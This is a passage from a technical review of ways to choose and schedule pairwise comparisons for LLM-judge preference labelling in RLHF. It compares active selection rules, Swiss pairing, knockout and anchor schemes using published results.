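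The judge, Qwen3 235B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness instead of comparing answers directly. The answer with the higher average won. The experiment therefore tests how the rules choose pairs, but not how well they handle the errors particular to a judge that compares answers.

Melikidze and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. The first was a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without using a reward model. The second was a new reward model, which they tested on the benchmark RewardBench 2. In the table, the quality gap is the average difference in judge score between the chosen and rejected answers. The policy gain is the average over four benchmarks, relative to a starting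 score of 0.506, and the reward-model gain is relative to 0.290.

| Rule | Answers it pairs | Quality gap | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers and one of the other three | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, as scored by the judge | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
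| InfoMax | The two whose result is most uncertain | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The winners of two random draws | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance and its hardest rival | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The winner of one random draw and the loser of another | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

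InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from the dueling bandit literature, and all three trained worse policies than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but its chosen answers averaged 4.86 and its rejected ones 4.58, so DPO trained the policy to prefer one strong answer over another that was nearly as good. InfoMax instead mostly selected small, older models, because their quality was the hardest to predict.

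DRTS differs from double Thompson sampling only in its second draw, which seeks a weak answer instead of a strong one. This change raises the average policy gain from 0.023 to 0.127. AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects this average because scores moved far more on it than on the other benchmarks. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.036 for random selection and 0.019 for double Thompson sampling, so the order stays the same.

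The savings in labels are also large for DPO. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by any of the three older bandit algorithms. DeltaQwen did slightly better than DRTS and DeltaUCB without any judge calls, but its pairs produced by far the worst reward model. It also lost much of its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO. Random selection and double Thompson sampling did well with those methods when the dataset was large, so their poor results with DPO are partly specific to that method.

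### Does the choice help the reward model itself?

The evidence is weaker for reward models than for policies. A reward model trained on actively chosen pairs needed about 40,000 labels to match one trained on the complete original dataset. DeltaUCB's gain of 0.339 in the table comes from a single run, after Melikidze and colleagues had tuned its settings on the same benchmark, whereas random selection has none to tune. When they repeated the process with five random seeds, DeltaUCB averaged +0.282 and DRTS +0.277, almost the same as the +0.278 from random selection's single run. Five reward models trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs averaged +0.298. The policy gains held up much better, at +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB.

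DeltaUCB also beat random selection for reward models on three other sets of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.039, again in single runs. A small real advantage is therefore plausible. Double Thompson sampling was worse than random selection on all four sets.

Li and colleagues found a similarly small difference with their uncertainty rule. They used 6,400 labelled pairs to train the last layer of a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged the results of five runs.

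| Fitting method | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum likelihood | 69.51% | 69.82% |
| Online update of Li and colleagues | 68.97% | 70.43% |

With standard fitting, active selection gained 0.31 points, less than the standard deviation between runs of 0.4 to 0.5 points. With the online update, which uses each label once instead of refitting on all the earlier ones, it gained 1.46 points. But the best active result was only 0.92 points above the best random one. The online update's clearer benefit was cutting training time from about 80 minutes to 25.

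*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) reports larger gains on a much smaller model, Pythia-70M. Its method estimates uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights of the last layer as normally distributed around their trained values. The spread depends on how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from those values. The method draws one plausible set of scores and takes the highest-scoring answer as the first candidate. It then chooses a rival that is strong, highly uncertain or a mixture of both.

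After 1,400 labels, the reward model predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, it predicted 63.5% correctly, compared with 54.9% for random pairs, in one run. These results are for the best of five mixture settings, but all five beat random selection. The random baseline got slightly worse with two and a half times as many labels, which suggests that a single run of such a small model isn't very reliable. Another reward model supplied the labels instead of humans, and Cercola and colleagues did not test the policies.

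### Letting the policy choose its own labels

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself to choose pairs, because a separate uncertainty model may not identify which comparisons would help the policy learn. DPO implicitly assigns each answer a reward, which depends on how much more likely the policy is to produce that answer than it was at the start of training. For each candidate pair, ActiveDPO computes the gradient of each answer's reward with respect to the policy's weights and takes the difference between the two gradients. It selects the pair whose difference is least like those of the pairs already labelled.

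In each round, Lin and colleagues take 1,000 prompts with three new answers to each, which makes 3,000 pairs, and send 50 of those pairs for labelling. Before choosing the 50, they rescale all gradients to the same magnitude, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers.

ActiveDPO generally achieved higher rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods in tests with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries and long answers to questions. Lin and colleagues show these results only as curves, and they used the same reward model to supply the labels and score the outcome. The curves therefore show how quickly the policy's scores from that reward model rose, which may differ from how quickly people would judge its answers to be improving.

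One of the earlier active methods did worse than random selection on Llama-2. It selected pairs with a large difference in estimated reward, which helped at first by exposing mistakes in the estimates. Once the estimates had improved, it mostly selected pairs that the model already got right. This is the saturation problem that Zhang, Li and colleagues describe. DeltaUCB still worked despite this problem, perhaps because it also favours uncertain answers and its 30 models supply pairs with much larger differences.

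Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data, and more similarly on larger models than on smaller ones. If so, selection helps least with larger models and noisy judges, which is where someone running a large training run would most want it to help.

The extra computation is easier to justify with human labellers than with a model as judge. To choose 50 pairs, ActiveDPO runs 3,000 answers forward and backward through the policy. For a judge of similar size that answers without reasoning, this could take about as much computation as judging all 3,000 pairs. ActiveUltraFeedback also needs substantial computation before it can select pairs. Generating 30 answers per prompt and scoring them all in advance each took about 600 GPU hours, while selection took 32. In normal use, the judge would score only the two selected answers, but every model would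 still have to answer every prompt.

A rollout group is also a less favourable setting than a pool of 30 models. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS trained a much worse policy, while a pool of only the five largest and five smallest did nearly as well as all 30. The quality-gap rules need some clearly bad answers to pair with good ones, and eight answers from the same policy may not include any.

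### Turning comparisons into a judge that scores

Another way to reuse comparisons is to train the judge to give better scores. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that writes a critique of one answer and then scores it. The training data contain only pairs in which people preferred one answer, so there is no correct score to imitate.

IRPM (intergroup relative preference modeling) has the judge evaluate each answer in a pair four times. In the main version, each score for the preferred answer earns a reward of +1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for the rejected answer. The margin is larger when people strongly preferred one answer. GRPO then updates the judge, normalizing rewards separately within each answer's four evaluations.

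When Song and colleagues instead used the Bradley-Terry probability implied by the scores as the reward, training collapsed. The judge could keep increasing its reward by pushing scores further apart even after the order was right, so the scores drifted to extremes.

Song and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter judges on the same 21,000 pairs and tested them on two benchmarks.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
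|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM, scores one answer | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, scores one answer | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |

IRPM scored 0.6 points lower on average than the judge that sees both answers. It scored 4.7 points lower on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to style bias, but 3.5 points higher on JudgeBench. Across its benchmarks, IRPM gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two evaluations of each answer reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.5%. Ties would probably be more common in a rollout group, where the answers are more alike.

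IRPM is one of the few selection or scoring methods here whose developers tested them by training a policy with reinforcement learning. It needed eight judge calls to score eight answers per prompt, while a judge that compared each answer with four others needed 32. Trained with IRPM, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and did better than when trained with one of the two comparison judges. When IRPM evaluated each answer four times, also using 32 calls, the policy reached 56.6% and beat the one trained with the other comparison judge, RM-R1, as well.

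The IRPM judge took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for RM-R1. Training the IRPM judge took 22 hours longer, but the policy run was 61 hours shorter, saving 39 hours overall. At 350 seconds saved per step, it takes about 226 steps to make up for the extra judge training time. But the policy trained on questions with known answers, so the result may not hold for stories or research reports.

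### When the scorer falls behind the policy

A trained scorer learns from answers that existed when the labels were collected. As the policy improves, it produces answers unlike those in the training data, and the scorer may no longer rank them correctly. A judge that compares the current answers can also make mistakes, but it does not depend on estimates fitted to an earlier policy's answers.

None of these studies measured how quickly a scorer loses accuracy as the policy changes. Lin and colleagues generate new answers in every round, because a policy that has improved can learn little from comparisons of its old answers. They also found that the best data depend on the model. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B, which had been fine-tuned on different examples, on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the best results for one version produced the worst for the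 other. Labels that suit a policy early in training may therefore suit it poorly later.

A scorer's benchmark results don't show whether it will work well in training either. Melikidze and colleagues tried labelling answers with a small reward model that scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for their Qwen3 judge. In early experiments, policies trained on the reward model's labels were significantly worse.

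Refreshing the scorer with 10,000 new labels every 250 steps would still take only 40,000 comparisons over a 1,000-step run, or 9% of the number needed to judge every pair. Every 250 steps may not be often enough, so a developer would have to check by comparing the scorer's rankings of fresh answers with those of a stronger judge.

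## How does Swiss pairing work, and how close does it come to comparing every pair?

If the judge compares fresh answers at every training step, the system doesn't rely on an outdated scorer, but it needs a way to skip some of the comparisons. Swiss pairing, which chess organizers use for tournaments too large for a round-robin, matches entrants with similar records for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates nobody. With about a third of the comparisons, Swiss schedules have produced rankings fairly close to those from all pairs. Most of that evidence comes from ranking whole models over hundreds of prompts, whereas each training step ranks eight answers to one prompt using a dozen or so verdicts.

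### Three rounds for eight answers

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) uses Swiss pairing to rank mathematics problems by their relevance to another problem. The judge compares random pairs in the first round. In each later round, every candidate problem meets a new opponent whose number of wins is as close as possible to its own. Twenty rounds for 150 candidates take 1,500 comparisons, or 13% of the 11,175 possible pairs.

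For eight answers, three rounds take 12 comparisons instead of 28. In the example below, the judge makes one mistake. In the first round, it prefers G, the second-worst answer, to B, the second-best.

| Round | Comparisons, winner first | Wins after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–D, G–B (wrong), C–F, E–H | One: A, C, E, G. None: B, D, F, H |
| 2 | A–C, E–G, B–D, F–H | Two: A, E. One: B, C, F, G. None: D, H |
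| 3 | A–E, B–C, F–G, D–H | Three: A. Two: B, E, F. One: C, D, G. None: H |

B still finishes with two wins and G with one, as they should, but the mistake hurts C and D. It puts B among the first-round losers, where B beats D in the second round and C in the third. C and D finish with one win each, behind the worse answers E and F. If the reward is the share of comparisons won, C gets an advantage of −0.58 instead of the +0.65 it would get if a perfect judge compared every pair. F gets +0.58 instead of −0.65. Without the mistake, B, C and D could each have finished with two wins, and E, F and G with one.

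In a round-robin, the same mistake would change only two win rates. B would win five comparisons instead of six, G would win two instead of one, and no advantage would change sign. Errors spread further under Swiss pairing because later pairings depend on earlier verdicts. The judge that is right 80% of the time makes an average of 2.4 errors in 12 comparisons.

Swiss pairing is better at finding the best and worst answers than at ordering the middle ones. With a perfect judge, A always finishes with three wins, B with two, G with one and H with none, while the answers from C to F can finish with one or two, depending on their opponents. If each answer met three random opponents instead, B would avoid A and finish unbeaten in 57% of groups.

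With the 80% judge, A is the one unbeaten answer in only 51% of groups, the same as in a single-elimination knockout. But in Swiss pairing A is still compared after a loss, so it wins at least two of its three comparisons in 90% of groups.

### Adjusting for opponents

Raw win counts need an adjustment because answers that do well meet stronger opponents. Without one, an early loss lowers an answer's ranking less than it should, and a policy might learn to exploit this. Chess organizers often break ties in favor of the player with the higher Buchholz score, which is the sum of the points scored by that player's opponents.

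The table applies this to the example and adds strengths from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 12 verdicts.

| Answer | Opponents | Wins | Buchholz score | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, C, E | 3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| B | G, D, C | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | F, A, B | 1 | 7 | 0.0 |
| D | A, B, H | 1 | 5 | −0.9 |
| E | H, G, A | 2 | 4 | 0.9 |
| F | C, H, G | 2 | 2 | 0.0 |
| G | B, E, F | 1 | 6 | −0.3 |
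| H | E, F, D | 0 | 5 | −2.6 |

The Buchholz score correctly puts C first among the answers with one win. It only breaks ties, so it can't move C above F. It also puts G above D, partly because G was paired with stronger opponents after its undeserved win.

Bradley-Terry can correct more, since it estimates all the strengths together. But after three Swiss rounds, one of the eight answers always has no losses and another has no wins, so an ordinary fit would give them infinite strengths. A penalty on large strengths prevents this, though its size can affect the order because twelve verdicts contain so little information. The table uses a light penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared strengths, which makes C and F practically equal. With a penalty ten times as large, F is ahead of C again.

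With more rounds, adjusting for opponents seems to help. In *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments*, Csató (2015) reanalyzed the 2010 Chess Olympiad, in which 149 teams played 11 rounds and only 7.3% of the possible pairs met. The official ranking ordered teams by match points and used a version of the Buchholz score only as the third tie-break. Csató instead estimated all the teams' strengths together from the match results. Csató's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the teams' pre-tournament ratings, compared with 0.94 for the official ranking. Those ratings measure true strength imperfectly, but the result suggests that the adjustment removed some of the luck in which opponents each team faced.

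### Why pair close answers?

Under Bradley-Terry, comparisons between closely matched answers are the most informative, because a verdict's information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first answer wins. A comparison between two equally good answers gives about five times as much information as one in which one answer has a 95% chance of winning.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. But cycles and position bias are generally more common among close answers, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-4-Turbo. Swiss pairing therefore gives the judge more of the comparisons where its biases matter most.

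### A simulation with 100 items

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) introduces a variant called Swiss InfoGain that uses $p(1-p)$ directly. It keeps a running estimate of each item's strength using Elo ratings, as in chess. In each round it computes $p$ for the possible pairs, favours those with the highest $p(1-p)$, and discards pairs whose result is nearly certain. Unlike ordinary Swiss pairing, it can match items with different records.

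Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested Swiss InfoGain on 100 simulated items whose true values came from a normal distribution. With about 550 comparisons per method, both Swiss InfoGain and an ordinary Swiss tournament estimated the true values better than a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs. Two methods that used all 4,950 pairs reached a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. They report that Swiss InfoGain did better than these two methods with a ninth as many comparisons.

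Their second experiment casts doubt on that saving. They write that Swiss InfoGain needs "fewer than 2500 pairs" on average, and their other results imply a number close to 2,500. For example, they report that all-pairs comparison needs more than 15,000 comparisons, or about three complete round-robins, to clearly beat Swiss InfoGain. They call this an 83% gain in efficiency, which matches using 2,500 comparisons instead of 15,000. If the method does need 2,500, it saves about half of a single round-robin instead of eight ninths. The published pseudocode doesn't settle the question because it omits the step that discards uninformative pairs.

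Halving the number of comparisons would be useful, but these conditions favour the method. The simulated judge has no persistent errors or position bias, and its verdicts follow nearly the same formula that the method uses to choose pairs. Each item also takes part in 11 comparisons when the total is 550 and in 50 when it is 2,500, whereas an answer in a rollout group of eight has only seven possible opponents. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos did not train a reward model or a policy.

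### Rankings of real models

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) compared Swiss schedules with all pairs when ranking nine language models by the jokes they wrote. The models wrote jokes for two sets of prompts, one with 300 news headlines and one with 400 prompts of several kinds. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B judged the same pairs of jokes, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into a ranking. The full schedule used 36 pairs per prompt, and the Swiss schedules used 12 or 8.

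The main results are Kendall correlations of 0.889, 0.861 and 0.806 for the three budgets. A Kendall correlation is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Each figure is an average of four correlations, two of which compare the same judge's rankings on the two sets of prompts, although Ajayi and Mitra present the figures as agreement between the judges. The table shows the agreement between judges separately. Its last column, calculated from the published ranks, compares the Llama judge's Swiss rankings with its own ranking from all pairs.

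| Pairs per prompt | Reported average | Agreement between judges, headlines | Agreement between judges, mixed prompts | Llama judge, agreement with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.806 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.72 |

The last column is the most relevant, and its values are the same for both sets of prompts. (For headlines with 12 pairs, Ajayi and Mitra report 0.889, but their published ranks give 0.83.) With a third of the comparisons, three of the 36 pairs of models change order, and with 22% of the comparisons, five do. The first, eighth and ninth places never change. Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for this measure. With eight pairs per mixed prompt, the two judges agreed perfectly, even though the Llama judge's ranking was further from its full ranking than with 12 pairs.

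The headline results with eight pairs per prompt also show that raw win rates can be misleading. Llama 3.3 70B won 42.3% of its comparisons and Qwen 3 32B won 31.8%, but with all pairs they won 21.8% and 45.0%. The Bradley-Terry fit corrected the order of these two models but reversed another pair. It ranked GPT OSS 120B third and HumorGen-7B sixth, although their raw win rates were 35.7% and 66.5%. With all pairs, GPT OSS 120B was sixth and HumorGen-7B was fourth, so the raw win rates had ordered these two correctly.

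Even the smallest of these budgets was 2,400 verdicts on headlines for nine models. A rollout group gets 12 verdicts for eight answers, so its ranking will be far less accurate.

Xu and colleagues used a related method, Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking, which adds models to a ranking one at a time. A new model first meets a random opponent. The method then refits a Bradley-Terry model and picks the closest-rated opponent that the new model hasn't met. It repeats this step until the new model has met about $\log_2 M$ of the $M$ models already ranked. Ranking 20 chatbots this way takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round-robin, which compares every pair. The resulting rankings agreed with people's votes on Chatbot Arena almost as well as round-robin rankings did. But each pairing covered a set of prompts, with four judge calls per prompt, so it was much less noisy than a single verdict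 on two answers.

### A policy trained with a Swiss schedule

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) used a Swiss-style schedule in reinforcement learning to train agents that fix software bugs. Tests show whether each attempt succeeded, but if all eight attempts at a task fail, they all get a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The method therefore has the policy compare its failed attempts in pairs. When judging, the policy also sees a correct solution, which it doesn't see when attempting the task.

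With fewer than five failed attempts, the judge compares every pair. With five or more, Swiss pairing sorts the attempts by wins in each round and pairs those with similar records, avoiding rematches where it can. The two attempts in each pair are shown in random order. For $n$ attempts, the number of rounds is the smaller of $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+2$ and $n-1$. Eight attempts take five rounds of four comparisons, which cover 20 of the 28 pairs. Six attempts also take five rounds, which cover all 15 pairs.

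The judge picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong, which gives the verdict a weight $\alpha$ of 1, 2 or 3. The method then finds the strengths $s_i$ that minimize

$$-\sum_{(i,j)}\alpha_{ij}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $i$ is the winner and $j$ the loser of each comparison. The first term is the Bradley-Terry fit, in which a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. The second is the penalty that keeps the strengths finite.

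The method standardizes these strengths and sets those within half a standard deviation of the mean to zero, so answers near the middle of the ranking get no extra reward or penalty. It rescales the rest to between −0.15 and +0.15 and adds them to the test reward. A failed attempt therefore always gets less than a successful one, which gets 1.

Wu and colleagues compared this with training on test results alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks of real software issues, averaged over three evaluation runs.

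| Policy | Training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with comparisons | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests only | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The comparisons improved every result, including three on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. Random extra rewards in the same range gave 30.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the rankings must have contained useful information, even though the judge was far from perfect. Its F1 agreement with a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect, and fell somewhat late in training. The evidence for the larger policy is weaker because its gain of 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation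 of 1.7 across evaluation runs.

These results support using comparisons to reward failed attempts, but they don't show that Swiss pairing works as well as comparing every pair. Wu and colleagues never trained a policy with all 28 pairs, and their schedule skips only eight of them. Zhang and colleagues did test Swiss pairing against all pairs, alongside the knockout tournaments of *ArenaRL*.

### Waiting for each round

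The pairs in each Swiss round depend on the previous round's results, so the judge must finish one round before the next can start. This can make a training step slower than with a round-robin, even though Swiss pairing uses fewer judge calls.

The table shows how long judging takes for a step with 16 prompts and eight answers per prompt, if each call takes ten seconds and the judge can process 64, 128 or 448 calls at once.

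| Calls at once | All pairs, 448 calls | Three Swiss rounds, 192 calls | Five Swiss rounds, 320 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| 128 | 40 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| 448 | 10 s | 30 s | 50 s |

Swiss pairing is faster when judging capacity is small, because the total time then depends mostly on the number of calls, but comparing every pair is faster when capacity is large, because the time then depends mostly on the number of rounds. Real calls also vary in length, especially when the judge reasons before answering, so each round has to wait for its slowest call. The matchmaking method of Xu and colleagues would be slower still. It would need only 15 comparisons to rank eight answers, but it runs them one after another, which would take 150 seconds here.

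A training system can hide some of the delay by starting to judge each group as soon as its eight answers are ready and using idle capacity for other prompts. In the run Wu and colleagues measured, the comparisons increased total training time by 19.86%. That figure includes all the judging, so it doesn't isolate the time spent waiting between rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that better batching and more overlap with other stages of training would reduce the added time.

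Another option is to choose some of the pairs in advance. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos used random pairs for half of the comparisons and Swiss pairing for the rest. With about 550 comparisons, this did worse than fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs alone, which needs no rounds.

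## Do knockouts and fixed reference answers train as good a policy as comparing every pair?

A knockout tournament or a single reference answer can produce rewards for eight answers from seven comparisons, while three Swiss rounds take 12 and comparing every pair takes 28. In two studies, policies trained with knockouts did about as well as those trained on every pair. Two studies also found that policies trained with one reference answer scored lower than those trained on every pair. Most of these results seem to come from single training runs, and runs vary so much that a small difference between schemes is weak evidence that one is better.

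### Comparing every answer with the same one

In anchor comparison, the judge compares each answer only with one reference, the anchor. Zhang and colleagues produce the anchor by greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most likely next token. They sample the other seven answers with some randomness. The judge reads each sampled answer next to the anchor, once in each order, and scores both. The anchor's score is its average over the seven comparisons, and the system ranks all eight answers by score.

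If the judge gave only wins and losses, an anchor would only divide the other answers into winners and losers. Suppose the anchor in the running example is D and the judge is perfect. A, B and C win, and E to H lose, but these results don't show that A is better than B. They separate 12 of the 21 pairs among the other seven answers. If the anchor is A, all seven lose and no pair is separated. A randomly chosen anchor separates seven of the 21 pairs on average.

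Scores can break these ties. If A scores 9 against the anchor and B scores 8, A ranks higher. But those scores came from separate calls, so the ranking again depends on the judge's scoring scale staying the same between calls.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of anchor, the model that all others are compared against, affects chatbot rankings. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was a mid-ranked model, Gemma 3 27B, whose ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, at 0.818. It was also the worst anchor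 with each of the other four judges, and its correlation fell as low as 0.662. Very weak models were poor anchors too.

The reason is the same as in the running example. According to DeepSeek-V3, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so two thirds of the comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Anchor rankings also needed more data, with their average agreement with people's votes catching up with that of all-pairs rankings only at about 600 prompts.

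Eight answers from one policy are closer in quality than 22 different models are, so an anchor that beats all the others is probably less common in training. But if greedy answers are usually better than sampled ones, a greedy anchor will often be near the top of the group, where most answers lose to it and it separates few pairs. If the permanent anchor is an outside model's answer, all eight answers will beat it once the policy has improved enough, and the differences in reward will shrink. This is one reason to replace old opponents with current ones.

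### A random pivot in training

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compares policies trained with all pairs and with an anchor, a randomly chosen answer from the group that the paper calls a pivot. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and the same small model was the judge. In each comparison, the judge scored both answers from 0 to 10, and an answer's reward was its average score. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o on AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard.

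| Reward | Judge calls for eight answers | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Random pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

The pivot policy did worse than the all-pairs policy on all four measures. The published intervals overlap on creative writing (12.6 to 15.1 for the pivot policy and 13.3 to 16.5 for the all-pairs policy). They don't overlap on hard prompts, where the pivot policy did no better than the untrained model. The intervals cover uncertainty in the benchmark results but not variation between training runs.

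Part of the gap may come from making fewer judge calls, not from using a pivot. Each answer's reward averages 14 scores when all pairs are compared, but only two when a pivot is used, except for the pivot's own reward. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters is probably noisy, and two scores average out less of that noise. Testing 14 calls on random pairs against the pivot's 14 would show whether the pivot is a good way to use so few calls.

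### How a knockout ranks eight answers

In a single-elimination knockout, the loser of each match leaves, so eight answers play seven matches over three rounds.

Knockouts suit tasks that need only one answer. *PairJudge RM* (2025), for example, uses one to pick a single solution from many attempts at a mathematics problem. It doesn't matter there whether the second-best solution loses in the first round or the last. But a policy update also uses the rewards of the four answers that lose their first match.

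The simplest reward is the number of matches an answer wins. The champion gets three points, the runner-up two, the semifinal losers one each, and the four first-round losers none. After GRPO's normalization, the advantages are +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83.

With the 80% judge, the best answer, A, wins all three matches only 51% of the time. It loses its first match in 20% of groups, and the update then discourages it as strongly as it discourages the worst answer. A round-robin with the same judge puts A below the group mean in only 3% of groups. The random draw also causes errors even with a perfect judge. B meets A before the final in 43% of brackets, and in 14% it meets A in the first round and gets no points.

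Repeating the knockout with new random draws averages out this luck, but the result still differs from the all-pairs rewards. The table shows both sets of rewards for a perfect judge.

| Answer | Average points per knockout | Advantage, many knockouts | Advantage, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | +2.32 | +1.53 |
| B | 1.43 | +0.61 | +1.09 |
| C | 1.00 | +0.14 | +0.65 |
| D | 0.69 | −0.21 | +0.22 |
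| E | 0.46 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| F | 0.29 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| G | 0.14 | −0.80 | −1.09 |
| H | 0.00 | −0.96 | −1.53 |

Repeated knockouts put the answers in the right order but give A almost four times B's advantage and D a negative one. Their rewards therefore fall between full-rank and winner-only rewards. A policy trained on them could be better or worse than an all-pairs policy, even if both schemes ranked every group perfectly.

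In double elimination, an answer that loses once moves to a second bracket and is eliminated only if it loses again. The winners of the two brackets meet in the final. Eight answers need 14 matches, or 15 if the unbeaten finalist loses and the final is replayed. With the 80% judge, A wins the tournament 66% of the time. It finishes in the bottom half in 10% of groups, compared with 20% under single elimination.

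### Seeding the bracket

Zhang and colleagues found knockouts very sensitive to the initial draw, because good answers could eliminate each other early. They use the anchor to arrange the bracket:

1. The judge compares each of the seven sampled answers with the greedy anchor, which gives a provisional ranking of all eight (the seeds).
2. In the first round, seed 1 plays seed 8, seed 2 plays seed 7, seed 3 plays seed 6, and seed 4 plays seed 5. The top two seeds start in opposite halves of the bracket, so they can meet only in the final.
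3. The judge scores both answers of each match in both orders. The answer with the higher total advances.
4. The system ranks the answers by how long they survived. It orders answers that left in the same round by their accumulated scores.
5. The top answer gets a reward of 1, the bottom answer gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced between them.

This takes seven comparisons for seeding and seven for the bracket. Running each comparison in both orders makes 28 judge calls, half of the 56 needed for all pairs. The seeding comparisons can run at the same time, but the three rounds of the bracket must run in sequence.

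Accurate seeds keep B away from A until the final, but they do less to protect A from a wrong verdict. With the 80% judge, A still has a 51% chance of winning the bracket. If A loses in the first round, it can finish no higher than fifth, with an advantage of −0.22 at best. Real judges are usually more accurate when answers differ a lot, and the top seed first faces the lowest seed, so early upsets should be rarer in practice than in this example.

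### Five schemes on travel planning

To compare the schemes, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of travel planning with search and navigation tools. They then trained it with each scheme, using groups of eight answers and Qwen3-Max as the judge. The test set had 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as planning a day trip or finding places nearby. Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet compared each result with a reference answer from a strong commercial model.

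The first column of results gives the published mean win rates in percent, excluding ties. The last two columns show the search for nearby places and the average of the other four tasks separately.

| Scheme | Pairs for eight answers | Mean win rate | Nearby search | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
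| Swiss | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

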